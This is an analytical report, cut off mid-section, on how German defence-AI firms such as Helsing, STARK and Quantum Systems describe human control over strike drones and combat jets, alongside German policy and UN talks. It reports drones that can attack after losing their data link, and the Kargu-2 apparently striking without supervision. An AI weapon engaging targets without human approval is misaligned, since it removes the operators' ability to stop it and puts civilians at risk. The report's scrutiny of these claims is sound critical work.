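# Human-control claims of German defence AI firms such as Helsing

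## The companies, their weapons and the meaning of human control

Helsing, a defence technology company in Munich, writes AI software for weapons and builds drones. Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded it in March 2021. Reil had run a video-games company, Scherf had worked in the German defence ministry, and Köhler was a machine-learning engineer. At first Helsing sold only software for weapons that other firms built, such as the electronic-warfare version of the Eurofighter jet. It presented its own armed drone, the HX-2, in December 2024. In 2025 it agreed to buy the aircraft maker Grob and unveiled an uncrewed combat jet. Investors valued the company at $18 billion in July 2026.

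Quantum Systems, another German firm, makes reconnaissance drones. Florian Seibel, a former Bundeswehr helicopter pilot, started it near Munich in 2015, and Germany had supplied Ukraine with 619 of its Vector drones by April 2025. STARK, which Seibel helped set up in 2024, makes an armed drone called Virtus. The Bavarian firm 21strategies writes software that works out military tactics in simulated battles. Germany has argued about armed drones for a decade, and the industry presents itself partly by promising that a human keeps control. The meaning of that promise depends on the weapon and the definition of control.

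### Strike drones and radio jamming

A strike drone, or loitering munition, is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself when it hits its target, unlike larger drones that fire missiles and fly home. German newspapers usually call it a "Kamikazedrohne". It can search or wait over an area before it attacks, which an artillery shell cannot do.

In the simplest version, the operator finds a target in the video from the drone's camera and steers the drone into it by hand. The video and the operator's commands travel over a radio connection called a data link, which must hold until the last second but is easy to attack. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the drone uses, so that the drone's receiver can no longer pick out the commands, or the operator's receiver the video. The link is least reliable near the target, where the drone is far from its operator and close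 to the enemy's jammers, and where hills and buildings get in the way of the signal as the drone dives. Jammers also disrupt satellite navigation, whose signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground.

Makers have responded by moving work from the operator to a computer on board. The drone can find its way by comparing what its camera sees with a stored map. Automatic target recognition detects objects in the image and classifies them, for example as a tank. If the drone loses sight of a target that someone designated earlier, re-identification lets it find that target again, and terminal guidance steers it through the last part of the flight. (A drone can also trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot disturb, but the cable limits how far and how freely it flies.)

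These functions are not entirely new, as some guided missiles can already search for targets by stored signatures after launch and attack them without further help. Navigating, labelling objects and keeping aim can each be described as harmless, but a drone that does all three has most of what it needs to complete an attack with nobody watching. Whether it may do so then depends on how its makers and users have configured it.

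### In the loop and on the loop

A weapon with a human "in the loop" cannot attack until a person has approved that attack. A weapon with a human "on the loop" can attack without approval, but a person watches and can stop it.

Suppose a strike drone is circling above a road behind the front, and its software marks one vehicle as a tank. With a human in the loop, the drone keeps circling until the operator approves an attack on that vehicle. With a human on the loop, the operator gets a ten-second warning, and the drone dives unless the operator aborts. An attentive operator who sees a tank gets the same result either way. But if the operator is distracted, unsure or asleep, the drone destroys the vehicle only in the second case.

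If a jammer cuts the link before the operator has done anything, the first drone has no approval and has to break off. The second has lost its supervisor, and if it attacks anyway, there is no longer a human on the loop, however the manufacturer describes the system.

In the awkward intermediate case, the operator approves the attack on the tank, the link fails, and the drone flies on alone for half a minute, finds the tank again and hits it. Because a person approved the attack, the drone meets the definition of having a human in the loop. But once the link had failed, nobody could have called the drone back if an ambulance had pulled up beside the tank, or noticed if the software had locked on to a tractor.

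Human control also depends on what the operator approved. An operator who approves a strike on a specific vehicle has approved one attack. If the operator instead approves strikes on any tank on a given road in the next twenty minutes, the software chooses the target, and the operator is not in the loop in the sense used here, even though a human gave the order.

### Why a button is not enough

The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the international debate in 2013 because of cases like these. States have never agreed on a definition, but the basic idea is that a person who presses "approve" controls an attack only if they could sensibly have decided otherwise.

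Human control depends partly on how much time a person has to decide. Thomas Küchenmeister, who speaks for the campaign Stop Killer Robots in Germany, told the news agency dpa that control hardly exists when soldiers have only seconds to check whether a machine's proposal respects the law of war. His example, in dpa-AFX's *Killerroboter*, was Lavender, an Israeli system that uses AI to identify targets. The same report mentions Clarity, a Helsing product that evaluates military data and proposes targets, and Helsing's assurance that the human keeps control. Both remarks could be true of the same product, since an officer who could examine the proposed targets in an hour can do little except agree to them in four seconds.

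The demand for time can go too far. Missile defences have to react within seconds, and a rule requiring slow deliberation there would leave people undefended. Karl-Hans Bläsius, a retired computer scientist from Trier who studies the risk of accidental nuclear war, acknowledged in Berliner Zeitung's *Atomkrieg aus Versehen* that there is not always time for human checks, but said that human influence can lower the risk in many situations.

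Bläsius's main worry was that information in war is vague, uncertain and incomplete, so he argued that no AI can safely make decisions based on it. Human operators have the same problem, and much of what they know also comes from the machine. Target-recognition software assigns a probability to each object, and someone has to set the threshold above which an object appears on the screen as a possible target. If the threshold is too low, the screen fills with objects that are not targets, and if it is too high, real targets are missed. Whoever sets it shapes the decision before the operator sees anything, so the operator needs to know something about the system as well as the scene below. German diplomats have accepted this. According to the Berlin think tank SWP (2021), they defined human control partly by whether the operator knows enough about the weapon system and its surroundings.

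Finally, the operator must be able to refuse. This requires an abort command to reach the drone, which jamming can prevent. It also depends on psychology, because people who work with automated advice tend to stop questioning it, a habit called automation bias. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found that neither training nor explicit instructions to double-check reliably prevent it, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Researchers have linked automation bias to fatal errors in the Iraq war of 2003, when crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two jets from their own side, one British and one American.

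Advocates of human control do not always admit that it involves a trade-off with speed. Operators who examine every proposal give up much of the speed for which the army bought the software, and they have to trust the software on any proposal they don't examine. Better screen design may ease this trade-off, but it is hard to see how it could remove it.

One reply is that people can exercise control before launch. Engineers can limit what a weapon is able to attack, and a commander can limit the area, the duration and the type of target. SWP describes a joint paper in which Germany, Austria, Brazil and five other states similarly argued that the basis for human control over targeting should already exist when engineers develop the weapon. Adding such limits to supervision in flight seems clearly right, but if they replace it, control depends on how accurately the commander forecasts who will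 be on the road when the drone arrives.

### Innere Führung

In Germany the ability to refuse also has a legal and moral history. The Bundeswehr's leadership philosophy, Innere Führung ("inner leadership"), binds soldiers to the constitution, the law and their own conscience. Wolf Graf von Baudissin and other reformers developed it in the 1950s, when West Germany was building a new army after the crimes in which the Wehrmacht had taken part. Its ideal is the "citizen in uniform", a soldier who keeps the rights of a citizen, as far as military duty allows, and who obeys because he or she understands the purpose of the order. German military law gives this ideal some legal force. Soldiers may disregard an order that violates human dignity, and they must not carry out an order if doing so would be a crime. They can live up to this ideal only if they know what is about to happen while they can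 still refuse, so the tradition bears directly on weapons that complete an attack by themselves.

### The dispute over armed drones, up to 2022

Germany's long political dispute over drones concerned a different kind of aircraft. From 2010 the Bundeswehr flew leased Israeli Heron 1 drones over Afghanistan, for reconnaissance only. Thomas de Maizière, the Christian Democratic defence minister, began to argue for armed drones in 2012. He and his successors argued that soldiers under fire should not have to wait for a jet when a drone is already overhead. Opponents, with the American drone war in Pakistan and Yemen in mind, feared that a government would use force more readily if it risked no pilots. Some also expected armed drones to lead eventually to autonomous ones.

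The decision was then postponed from one parliamentary term to the next. In their 2013 coalition agreement, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats made any purchase conditional on first reviewing the legal and ethical questions. Defence minister Ursula von der Leyen chose the larger Heron TP in 2016, but the Social Democrats stopped the deal in 2017. In 2018 the Bundestag's budget committee approved leasing the aircraft without weapons. The ministry held public discussions in 2020 and came out in favour of arming the drones, but in December the Social Democrats' leadership declared that the country had not yet debated the matter enough. Fritz Felgentreu, the party's defence spokesman in parliament, gave up his post in protest.

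The next coalition, of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats, accepted armed drones but rejected lethal autonomous weapons in its agreement of November 2021. In April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the budget committee approved funding for the Heron TP's missiles.

Throughout these years, nearly everyone assumed that a crew would watch the video and fire each missile. They argued about the ethics of killing from a distance and about when a government would resort to it. The 2022 approval does not settle how a human would control a strike drone whose data link is broken, a question the Heron TP did not raise.

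### Germany's position on autonomous weapons

The federal government calls its policy the two-tier approach. The Foreign Office explained it to the news site heise online after the UN weapons conference of November 2026, in a report that the aggregator Head Topics reposted as *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. Germany wants to ban fully autonomous weapons "die vollständig der Verfügungsgewalt des Menschen entzogen sind" (that lie completely outside human control) and regulate weapons with autonomous functions. Human control is "zwingend erforderlich" (imperative) in developing and using the latter. The defence ministry told the Berliner Zeitung in the same month that, within a responsible chain of command, the decision to use military force must remain "lückenlos beim Menschen" (with human beings, without a gap).

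The wording has a long history. Three successive German coalition agreements contained at least a sentence against weapons outside human control, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, the foundation close to the Christian Democrats. For years German diplomats called for the "Ächtung" of such weapons, a word that means something between outlawing and condemning. SWP pointed out that this need not mean a legally binding ban.

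The first tier would ban only weapons that are completely outside human control. Read literally, the ban would cover very few weapons that an army would want, because somebody switches on almost every weapon. A drone that a soldier launches toward a chosen area, for example, is not completely outside human control in any ordinary sense. Most of the practical questions fall to the second tier, whose rules do not exist yet. dpa-AFX reported the German aim differently, as a ban on fully autonomous systems that target people, which would not cover a drone that targets only tanks.

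The Berliner Zeitung noted that the ministry's answer also left open whether a person must approve each attack or one approval before launch is enough. The ministry did not name any weapon with autonomous functions that the Bundeswehr uses or is buying, although the newspaper had asked.

The defence ministry wrote in its summer 2026 concept for military AI that not every use of a weapon requires human interaction, and that the degree of interaction depends on the "konkreten Operationskontext" (specific operational context). These passages come from a Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung article, which the regional news site Presse Augsburg summarised in *Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen*. They are consistent with the promise of a human decision "without a gap" only if that decision can be a general one, made once and covering whatever the weapon does afterwards.

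Experts disagree about the paper. Jutta Weber, who studies technology at the University of Paderborn, objected that it leaves entirely open where in the kill chain, the sequence from identifying a target to attacking it, a human must decide. Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University in Munich called the paper almost a textbook example because it does justice to a complex subject. Sauer has a point, since a ship's defence against missiles and a drone over a village should hardly follow the same rule. But Weber's objection is more serious for testing a manufacturer's claim. If official policy does not specify which decisions a human must make, a company can comply by offering a human in the loop, a human on the loop, or perhaps only a human who launches the weapon.

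International law has not filled the gap. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which 128 states restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers, held its review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. In September its expert group had agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. But the conference could act only by consensus, and Russia refused to adopt the agenda. Almost 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, while the United States, Israel, Belarus and Britain had reservations about committing to one. Germany wanted to negotiate a treaty, but its delegation made clear during the week that it would accept less to reach agreement, according to ZDFheute's *Killerroboter*.

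The talks produced less than that. The expert group now has two years to elaborate an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a treaty remained open, while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The Foreign Office says it is ready to negotiate a binding protocol but does not rule out supporting a different mandate. It opposes moving the talks to a separate forum, as states once did to ban anti-personnel mines, because it expects the leading military powers to stay away.

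The Left Party introduced a motion asking the Bundestag to commit the government to a binding ban and binding rules on autonomous weapons systems (Bundestag press service, *Linke fordert Verbot und Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme*, 2026). The Bundestag rejected it on 12 November, with only the Greens and the Left voting in favour.

The clearest German statement about strike drones comes from the Bundestag's research service, whose opinions inform members of parliament and do not bind the government. In an unpublished opinion obtained by the Süddeutsche Zeitung, the service's lawyers concluded that launching a weapon and defining its target is not sufficient human control if the weapon operates without a continuous data link or loses it on the way. They considered such attacks lawful only within narrow limits, for example in remote desert or on the high seas. Presse Augsburg's *Bundestags-Gutachten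 sieht Bedenken bei Bundeswehr-Kamikazedrohnen* reports both the opinion and the Bundeswehr's current plans. The Bundeswehr is buying strike drones from Helsing, STARK and the established arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, some of which can attack without a data link, and intends them mainly for its new brigade in Lithuania.

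## What Helsing and other German drone makers promise

Helsing's best-known promise appears on the web page for its HX-2 strike drone: "A human operator stays in or on the loop for all critical decisions." Just before that sentence, Helsing claims that the drone can still "search for, re-identify and engage targets" when its data link is down. Further down, the company calls the human role a principle and says that enforcing it takes conviction and technological leadership, since adversaries take shortcuts. Helsing does not define "in the loop", "on the loop" or "critical" on the page.

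### What "or" and "critical" leave open

Because the promise contains an "or", the company can keep it by meeting only the easier condition, "on the loop", which lets the drone attack unless somebody stops it in time. A member of parliament who reads the page can therefore count only on this weaker form of control.

Helsing may well mean more than the sentence says, and several readings fit it. The army that buys the drone may be able to choose between two settings. It would be reassuring if the operator approves every attack and only monitors navigation. Or the drone may need approval while the data link works but not after the link is lost, which would not be reassuring.

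The promise depends even more on which decisions count as "critical". Between launch and impact, a person or a computer must decide where the drone searches, which object counts as a target, whether to attack it, and whether to carry on if the scene changes. If Helsing regards only the launch and the choice of search area as critical, it keeps the promise even when a drone picks its own target inside that area. But if the decision to carry on is also critical, Helsing cannot keep the promise once a drone loses its link, because a supervisor who cannot reach the drone is not on the loop.

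The claim that the drone can attack without a signal is consistent with the promise of a human role only if people have made every critical decision before the signal disappears. An operator could choose a tank on the screen and leave the drone to finish the attack. The word "re-identify" suggests something like this, since a drone can only re-identify what someone or something has already identified. "Search for" is harder to reconcile with it, because a drone that searches without a signal may find a vehicle that no human has looked at.

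A product page can reasonably be less detailed than a technical specification. The armies that buy the HX-2 presumably get manuals that describe its modes exactly, and a firm that sells to several countries has a reason to leave room for different national rules. But Helsing makes this promise to the public, which doesn't get those manuals.

### How the wording changed

Helsing co-founder Gundbert Scherf made a simpler version of the promise in June 2024, six months before the company presented the HX-2. Airbus (2024) had just announced that Helsing would supply AI for its Wingman, an uncrewed aircraft meant to accompany fighter jets. "We will always have a human in the loop", Scherf said, but he added in the same sentence that the most dangerous parts of an uncrewed mission would involve a high degree of autonomy. Airbus also said in the announcement that the pilots in the accompanying jets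 "always have the decision-making authority".

Helsing (2024) used different wording when it launched the HX-2 in December 2024. Scherf said the drone offered autonomy through software and AI "while retaining full human control and oversight". According to the same press release, a single operator could control a swarm of several HX-2s. By mid-2025, the "in or on the loop" wording was also in use. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private technology companies, repeated it in a profile of Helsing alongside the phrase about full human control. The product page still carried the "in or on the loop" wording in January 2026.

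Scherf's spoken assurances have remained stronger than that. In an interview that osna.fm's *Helsing Founder Urges Europe to Arm NATO's Eastern Flank* reported in English in early 2026, he said "We are not building autonomous killer machines" and "No machine makes a decision for us". He said the AI automates reconnaissance, so that soldiers no longer have to examine images frame by frame. That is a fair description of image-analysis software, but it leaves out what Helsing itself advertises about the HX-2, whose software must determine whether the vehicle ahead is the right one when the link is down. That is a decision in the ordinary sense of the word, even if a person has made a more important one beforehand.

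There is only thin evidence that Helsing retreated from its promise, though the move from "in the loop" to "in or on the loop" looks like it. Scherf was talking about the Wingman in June 2024, and a company might sensibly promise more for an aircraft that flies with a human pilot nearby than for a strike drone a hundred kilometres from its operator. Still, Helsing claims on the HX-2 page that it has been committed to "these principles" since its founding, so either Scherf overstated a principle that was always "in or on", or the company has loosened one that used to be "in". The best explanation is probably that people in the industry say "in the loop" for any kind of human involvement, which would also be a good reason for Helsing to define its terms.

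Helsing's general ethics statement has been more stable. In September 2025 Helsing described its work as improving armed forces' existing hardware. By March 2026 it had rewritten that description to include deploying "our own software-defined hardware", but it had left the ethics text beneath unchanged. That text mentions only a "human-in-loop". So in early 2026 the formula on Helsing's drone page was weaker than the one in its ethics statement.

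### Helsing's ethics process and its choice of customers

Helsing says it backs this promise with an internal ethical decision process. All staff can contribute to the process and "critically challenge" it, both on technical questions and on where the company's products go and which nations may buy them. The company holds regular ethics workshops in which employees assess particular cases and practise weighing trade-offs. It also tries to think through difficult cases before they arise, and it reports that nearly every job candidate brings up ethics in the interview.

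Helsing's founders make the final decision on which countries may buy, according to Contrary Research. Staff can object, but Helsing does not claim that they can block a sale. This is normal for a company, and an objection from an engineer who would be hard to replace can carry weight without a formal veto. Scherf told osna.fm that many of his employees do not come from the arms industry and want to be able to stand behind the products morally. Helsing's ethics statement contains no example of a sale or feature that the company dropped because of staff objections, which makes it harder to judge how much those objections count.

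Helsing at first used the Democracy Index of the *Economist*'s research arm to choose customers, according to Contrary Research. The index scores countries on matters such as elections and civil liberties and sorts them into classes from full democracy to authoritarian regime. Helsing found that it didn't deal well with countries in the grey zone, or with the moral standards that a country holds itself to in war. Both complaints are reasonable. The index has for years classed Ukraine, which Helsing supplies with drones, as a "hybrid regime", one step below the democracies, and a country that scores well on elections may still be careless about whom it bombs.

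Helsing now says "quantitative and qualitative guidelines" help it think about potential customer countries. The company writes that the decision is often straightforward but sometimes requires more information. Its ethics statement includes neither the guidelines nor a list of countries it has turned down. The old index was crude, but outsiders could look up a country's score and ask Helsing to explain an exception. They cannot check a country against unpublished guidelines. Helsing also writes that its internal ethics processes must be "transparent and standardised" so that they provide accountability at the time and later, but it does not say to whom they are transparent. Colleagues who can read the minutes have some transparency, but outsiders know only who the customers are. Contrary Research listed them in 2025 as Germany, Ukraine and Estonia.

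Helsing's choice of customers is closely tied to human control because the company leaves much of the ethics to the buyer. It writes that sovereign democracies need control over "the ethical decisions and trade-offs involved", and that the technology should be understandable, transparent and auditable. If that means an army can set how much its drones do alone, Helsing's promise about the operator depends partly on the army's choice, which Helsing can influence mainly by choosing whom to sell to. Democracies can choose badly, and the ethics statement has no rule for a customer that stops being a democracy after the drones have arrived. Under the German defence ministry's concept for military AI, the degree of human interaction depends on the operational context.

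Helsing's statement is most informative about the operator. The company has found that how well a person scrutinises AI depends strongly on mental workload, fatigue, how reliable the AI seems and how engineers have designed the screen. This is the problem of automation bias, and by raising it Helsing in effect admits that a person with an "approve" button may have little control. Helsing says it works on these problems daily, but the statement contains no test results, such as how often operators in its trials noticed that the software had marked the wrong vehicle.

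A Helsing designer gives a little more detail in *The designer's role in ethical AI*, an undated essay on a personal website. The designer describes taking part in AI ethics reviews, building trial interfaces for moments when the AI is uncertain or wrong, and testing with operators the situations in which the AI might mislead them. The team also records the ethical reasons for its design decisions. The designer warns that operators cannot tell how far to trust the machine if a screen shows a confidence score of 72 per cent in the same style as one of 98 per cent, and that a designer who makes the override button hard to find has in effect handed authority to the software. The essay is good evidence that somebody at Helsing thinks hard about the right questions, but weaker evidence of what the firm usually does, because the designer introduces these practices as something he or she pushes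 for.

### The CA-1 Europa

In September 2025, Helsing unveiled the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat jet of three to five tonnes whose intended missions include precision strikes deep in enemy territory (Helsing, 2025). Helsing says in the announcement that it will supply a control system to support operators in "planning, controlling and surveilling assets in complex autonomous missions". Helsing's AI pilot, Centaur, can fly the jet. The company's page *CA-1 Europa Autonomous Uncrewed Combat Aerial Vehicle* describes the aircraft as "engineered for fully autonomous operations in contested and denied environments".

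Helsing does not repeat the HX-2 promise or state who approves an attack in either text. The principle on the HX-2 page, that a human needs to be in or on the loop for all critical decisions, is general, so the company presumably means it to cover the jet as well. A "fully autonomous" jet would not necessarily fire without approval. An aircraft can take off, navigate and dodge missiles by itself while a person on the ground approves each use of its weapons, and operators who control and watch a mission sound as if they could give that approval.

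The omission is odd, because in one respect the promise should be easier to keep for the CA-1. A strike drone that loses its link on the way to a target must attack, crash or try to get back on a battery that may not last, whereas a jet with its bombs in an internal bay is built to return. Helsing could therefore promise that the CA-1 will not attack without approval and will return if it cannot get any. Speed may be the obstacle, because the company advertises Centaur's "superior decision-making speed" in air combat, and a jet loses some of that speed if it waits for a human to answer.

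Helsing plans the first test flights of its CA-1 for 2027 and wants to deliver the first aircraft to the Bundeswehr before 2030, according to aero.de's *Helsing und Hensoldt machen Fortschritte bei CA-1* (2026).

### STARK and Quantum Systems

STARK, Helsing's direct competitor in strike drones, promises less. Its stated values include "the responsible use of technologies—especially AI and autonomy" and a commitment to work only with NATO member states and their closest allies, but they do not include the phrases "in the loop" or "on the loop". STARK's customer rule is cruder than Helsing's because a country can belong to NATO without being a democracy. Turkey, which the Democracy Index also classes as a hybrid regime, is a member. Anyone can check whether a country belongs to NATO, but STARK could interpret "closest allies" broadly.

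On its page for the Virtus strike drone, STARK gives the range, flight time and dive speed and explains how the drone navigates when satellite signals fail. As of October 2026, STARK did not state there who decides on an attack. At the drone's launch in April 2025, NextGen Defense wrote that Virtus could "identify, track, and engage targets" with the help of AI, and UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported STARK's claim that it could strike with limited or no communication with the operator. If it can, the question of who decides arises for Virtus just as it does for the HX-2.

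STARK comes closest to describing human control on its page for *MINERVA*, the software that controls the company's drones in groups. "Operators define mission behavior", STARK writes, while Minerva keeps the mission going under jamming. This gives people some control, but defining how a fleet should behave could mean choosing each target or only drawing a box on a map. The page also offers automated mission planning that "supports the operator at every step", so the company evidently expects an operator to be present. STARK mentions no step at which that operator approves an attack, either on this page or in its press release on trials of drone swarms with the Bundeswehr. There, STARK stresses how much the system should cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it, which includes any time taken for human approval.

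Philip Lockwood, STARK's managing director for international business, has been franker than the company is on its website. He considers fully autonomous strike drones within technological reach, according to OODA Loop's *Fully autonomous strike drones within technological reach, says German start-up*. His judgement is about what engineers could build and does not mean that STARK sells such a weapon.

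Florian Seibel, who helped set up the company, went further in a 2024 interview with Politico. He argued that Russian jamming was taking away the advantage of remotely piloted drones (Volpicelli 2024, *Meet Germany’s Lord of the Drones*). Drones would have to identify targets themselves, tell friend from foe and "in case of adversity — hit them" (quoted in DroneXL 2024). According to *The German drone lord wants to defend Europe with robots that kill*, Spotmedia's Romanian retelling of the interview, Seibel expected well-designed autonomous weapons to spare more civilians because they would distinguish them from combatants more accurately, and he compared doubters to people who distrust self-driving cars. He said his firm would make it possible for armies to use such weapons without human control, but the decision to do so was not his. If the German government refused, he said, nobody would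 use them that way.

An outsider can learn more from Seibel's statement than from most promises of human control, although it makes no such promise, because it separates what the weapon will be able to do from what an army will allow. Helsing's sentence about the loop does not separate the two, so a reader cannot tell whether the HX-2 is unable to attack without a human or is merely not supposed to.

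Seibel's other company, Quantum Systems, sounds quite different. It makes only reconnaissance drones and leaves the armed ones to STARK, according to Table.Media's *Project A-Gründer soll neuer CEO von Stark werden*. Vito Tomasi, who runs its British subsidiary, called it "a dangerous misconception" that fully autonomous drones are the future of defence. He writes that "Meaningful human control remains crucial" in *Autonomy is not intelligence*, a 2025 Business Reporter article sponsored by Quantum Systems. Humans need not operate every function by hand, he explains, but they should supply context, judgement and ethical responsibility "when needed", above all in complex or ambiguous situations. It is unclear who decides that a situation has become ambiguous. If the software must do so and then call a human, human control depends on how reliably it detects situations it can't handle.

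The promise is also fairly easy for Quantum Systems to make, since its drones carry no warheads. They can still carry out the first step of an attack. In the Bundeswehr trials that STARK described, a Vector from Quantum Systems did the reconnaissance and STARK's Virtus was there to strike. Someone who wanted to know whether a human controlled the whole sequence would have to ask both companies.

The table compares their statements. It leaves out Rheinmetall and the drone software maker Auterion, but this does not mean that they promise nothing.

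| Firm and product | Wording | Date | In or on the loop | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsing, AI for the Wingman (Airbus) | "we will always have a human in the loop" | June 2024 | In | None |
| Helsing, HX-2 launch | "retaining full human control and oversight" | December 2024 | Not specified | None |
| Helsing, HX-2 page | "in or on the loop for all critical decisions" | Copy of January 2026 | Either | None |
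| Helsing, CA-1 Europa page | "engineered for fully autonomous operations" | Copy of February 2026 | Not mentioned | None |
| STARK, Virtus page | No statement on who decides an attack | Copy of October 2026 | Not mentioned | None |
| STARK, Minerva page | "Operators define mission behavior" | Copy of November 2026 | Not mentioned | None |
| Quantum Systems, uncrewed systems in general (Business Reporter) | "Meaningful human control remains crucial" | 2025 | Not specified | Partial: judgement "when needed" |

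### Whose conscience

Helsing, STARK and Quantum Systems do not mention Innere Führung in any of these texts. Helsing refers to democracy in general. In May 2025, its home page gave the company's purpose as technological leadership, so that democratic societies can make sovereign decisions and "control their ethical standards" (Helsing, 2025). The general wording is unsurprising, since Helsing also sells to Estonia and Ukraine, whose soldiers are not trained in Innere Führung. The German firm that does use the term is 21strategies. Its founder wrote the study *Wie KI Innere Führung lernt* ("How AI learns Innere Führung"; Hofstetter, 2022) as part of GhostPlay, a research project that the Bundeswehr funds. An English version, *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"*, followed in 2023 (Hofstetter and Verbovszky, 2023).

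The missing term matters because Helsing's process mostly protects the conscience of its engineers, who can raise objections in Munich before a sale or during product development. Innere Führung is about the soldier's conscience at the moment of the attack. A company could satisfy all its employees and still build a drone that leaves the soldier no chance to refuse. Helsing's remarks on fatigue and screen design come closest to addressing the soldier's side, which is another reason to hope it publishes what it has learned.

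### The critics and the firms' replies

German critics have so far written more about the start-ups' money than about their promises. The Informationsstelle Militarisierung, an anti-militarist research group in Tübingen, complains in a long study of the sector (IMI (2025)) that Germans now discuss only how much and how fast to rearm. Franz Enders, also writing for the group (Enders, in *Aufrüstung mit Drohnen und KI*), describes the start-ups as a safe investment as long as the war in Ukraine continues and Kyiv keeps buying. He finds Helsing's self-presentation "großspurig" (boastful). He also points to a 2025 policy paper that called for mass purchases of combat drones and a thorough overhaul of military procurement. Tom Enders, the former head of Airbus, who sits on Helsing's supervisory board, co-wrote that paper.

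None of this shows that the promise of human control is false, since a firm can profit from a weapon and still build it responsibly. But Franz Enders also reports that the start-ups attack the existing rules for procurement and approval and want less bureaucracy. Some of those rules are surely too slow for drones that may be out of date within six months, but official approval is one of the few times anyone outside the company examines the weapon. A manufacturer should expect some suspicion if it asks the public to trust its internal ethics process while its allies press for lighter external checks.

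Other critics criticise the language. The University of Bonn's *Scenarios of Interaction* observes that the phrase "meaningful human control" calms public debate, although it often remains vague what the control consists of and what makes it meaningful. This criticism applies well to Tomasi's article and also to the phrase "critical decisions".

At least one other drone maker has changed its description of a weapon. In 2021 a UN panel of experts appeared to describe the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, as having attacked militias in Libya without human supervision. Its maker, STM, replied that the operator fully performs the drone's missions, in line with the "Man-in-the-Loop principle". Before the UN report came out, however, STM had advertised the drone as autonomous, according to an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC (2023)). Nothing comparable has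 come to light about Helsing, which has mentioned both autonomy and human control on the same page from an early stage. But the STM case shows why outsiders should keep old copies of product pages, and why a maker's assurance after an incident is poor evidence of what the weapon could do before it.

The firms' main answer is that restraint without strength helps nobody. Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe* reported that Scherf called European restraint without the ability to act "nothing more than weakness". Helsing's ethics statement makes the milder claim that open societies that care about ethics cannot leave the development of advanced weapons to others. When Politico put Seibel's views to Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, she replied that major powers once believed they needed biological weapons because their rivals were developing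 them. The comparison is imperfect, because germ weapons were hard to aim and of doubtful use in battle, whereas a drone that resists jamming is useful immediately. But it does show that a rival's work on a weapon has not always settled whether to develop it.

Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf who also runs a consultancy, makes a more technical defence. In *We Must Not Tie Our Own Hands*, he told Schindlbeck (2026) that a weapon that needs continuous approval from outside is open to jamming and cyberattack. He wants humans to define the target and assess the law, and then let the system act alone. He also agreed with a complaint by the head of Arx Robotics, another Munich start-up, that compulsory kill switches had made drones in Ukraine vulnerable. If the enemy can trigger the switch, Glauner said, the system becomes useless. Keeping a human on the loop does carry this risk,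 because the enemy can try to use any channel through which the operator can call off an attack.

Glauner's case against the human in the loop is weaker, since keeping a human in the loop does not require continuous approval. A person need only approve an attack on a particular tank once. Glauner's own proposal would therefore keep a human in the loop if "target" means that particular tank, but not if it means any tank in the district. Neither he nor Helsing says which is meant. Armies' real need for weapons that work under jamming does not justify this ambiguity.

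Secrecy might be a better reason. When Helsing held its first press day in Munich, after years in which newspapers had called it secretive, journalists had to leave their phones and computers in a secure room, Resilience Media reported. A weapons company has things to hide from Russia. If Helsing announced that its drone breaks off whenever approval fails to arrive, for instance, the enemy would know exactly when to jam it. But Helsing already advertises that the HX-2 can attack without a signal, so it would give away little by adding which decisions a person must have made before the signal is lost.

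## The HX-2 strike drone: when the human decides

Helsing's managers, in interviews with journalists, and Ukrainian soldiers who fly the HX-2 have given details that are missing from its product page. In most of their accounts, a person approves the attack after the drone finds its target and before it dives. If the radio link fails, the person's role depends on when it fails and how Helsing has set up the software for that customer.

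The HX-2 weighs 12 kilograms, a third of which is payload, and has four electric propellers. Helsing gives a range of up to 100 kilometres and a top speed of 220 km/h. Simon Brünjes, the company's vice-president for sales, gave Ukrinform slightly higher figures of 120 kilometres and 250 km/h. He put the cruising speed at only 80 to 90 km/h, which greatly affects how long the drone may fly without supervision.

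### One attack, step by step

An attack begins before anyone launches the HX-2, when another sensor finds the target. In Ukraine this is usually a reconnaissance drone. In an exercise in Kenya in October and November 2025, the British army used a ground robot called Gereon. *Unbemannte Systeme im Aufklärungs- & Wirkverbund* (2025), a paper by the robot's maker, ARX Robotics, in the Bundestag's lobby register, describes the exercise. The robot stood up to 12 kilometres from its operator and monitored the enemy's expected attack route. When vehicles appeared, its software classified the threat and sent their position and live video to a command post, where a decision-support system added a recommendation. Soldiers launched the HX-2s only after a commander had looked at the material and decided to attack.

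Helsing co-founder Niklas Köhler explained at a press briefing what the HX-2 does on its own, according to UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*. The drone receives a target report with coordinates and a short description, such as "main battle tank in position". The operator gives the launch command, and the drone flies to the area automatically.

In flight, the HX-2 navigates by matching hundreds of terrain features on its stored map to the view from a downward-facing camera, according to Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*. The operator does not need to steer but can redirect the drone while the link works. This way of navigating seems to depend on the weather. In 2026, a DW reporter saw a Ukrainian crew near Pokrovsk forced to abandon a flight when the sky clouded over and the pilot had difficulty navigating (*AI drones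 made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026).

Once the drone reaches the area, it looks for the target described in the report. Its automatic target recognition uses context as well as the camera image. Another sensor can help if it is still observing. In Kenya, Gereon gave the drones the target's current position and fresh images so that they would recognise it on arrival.

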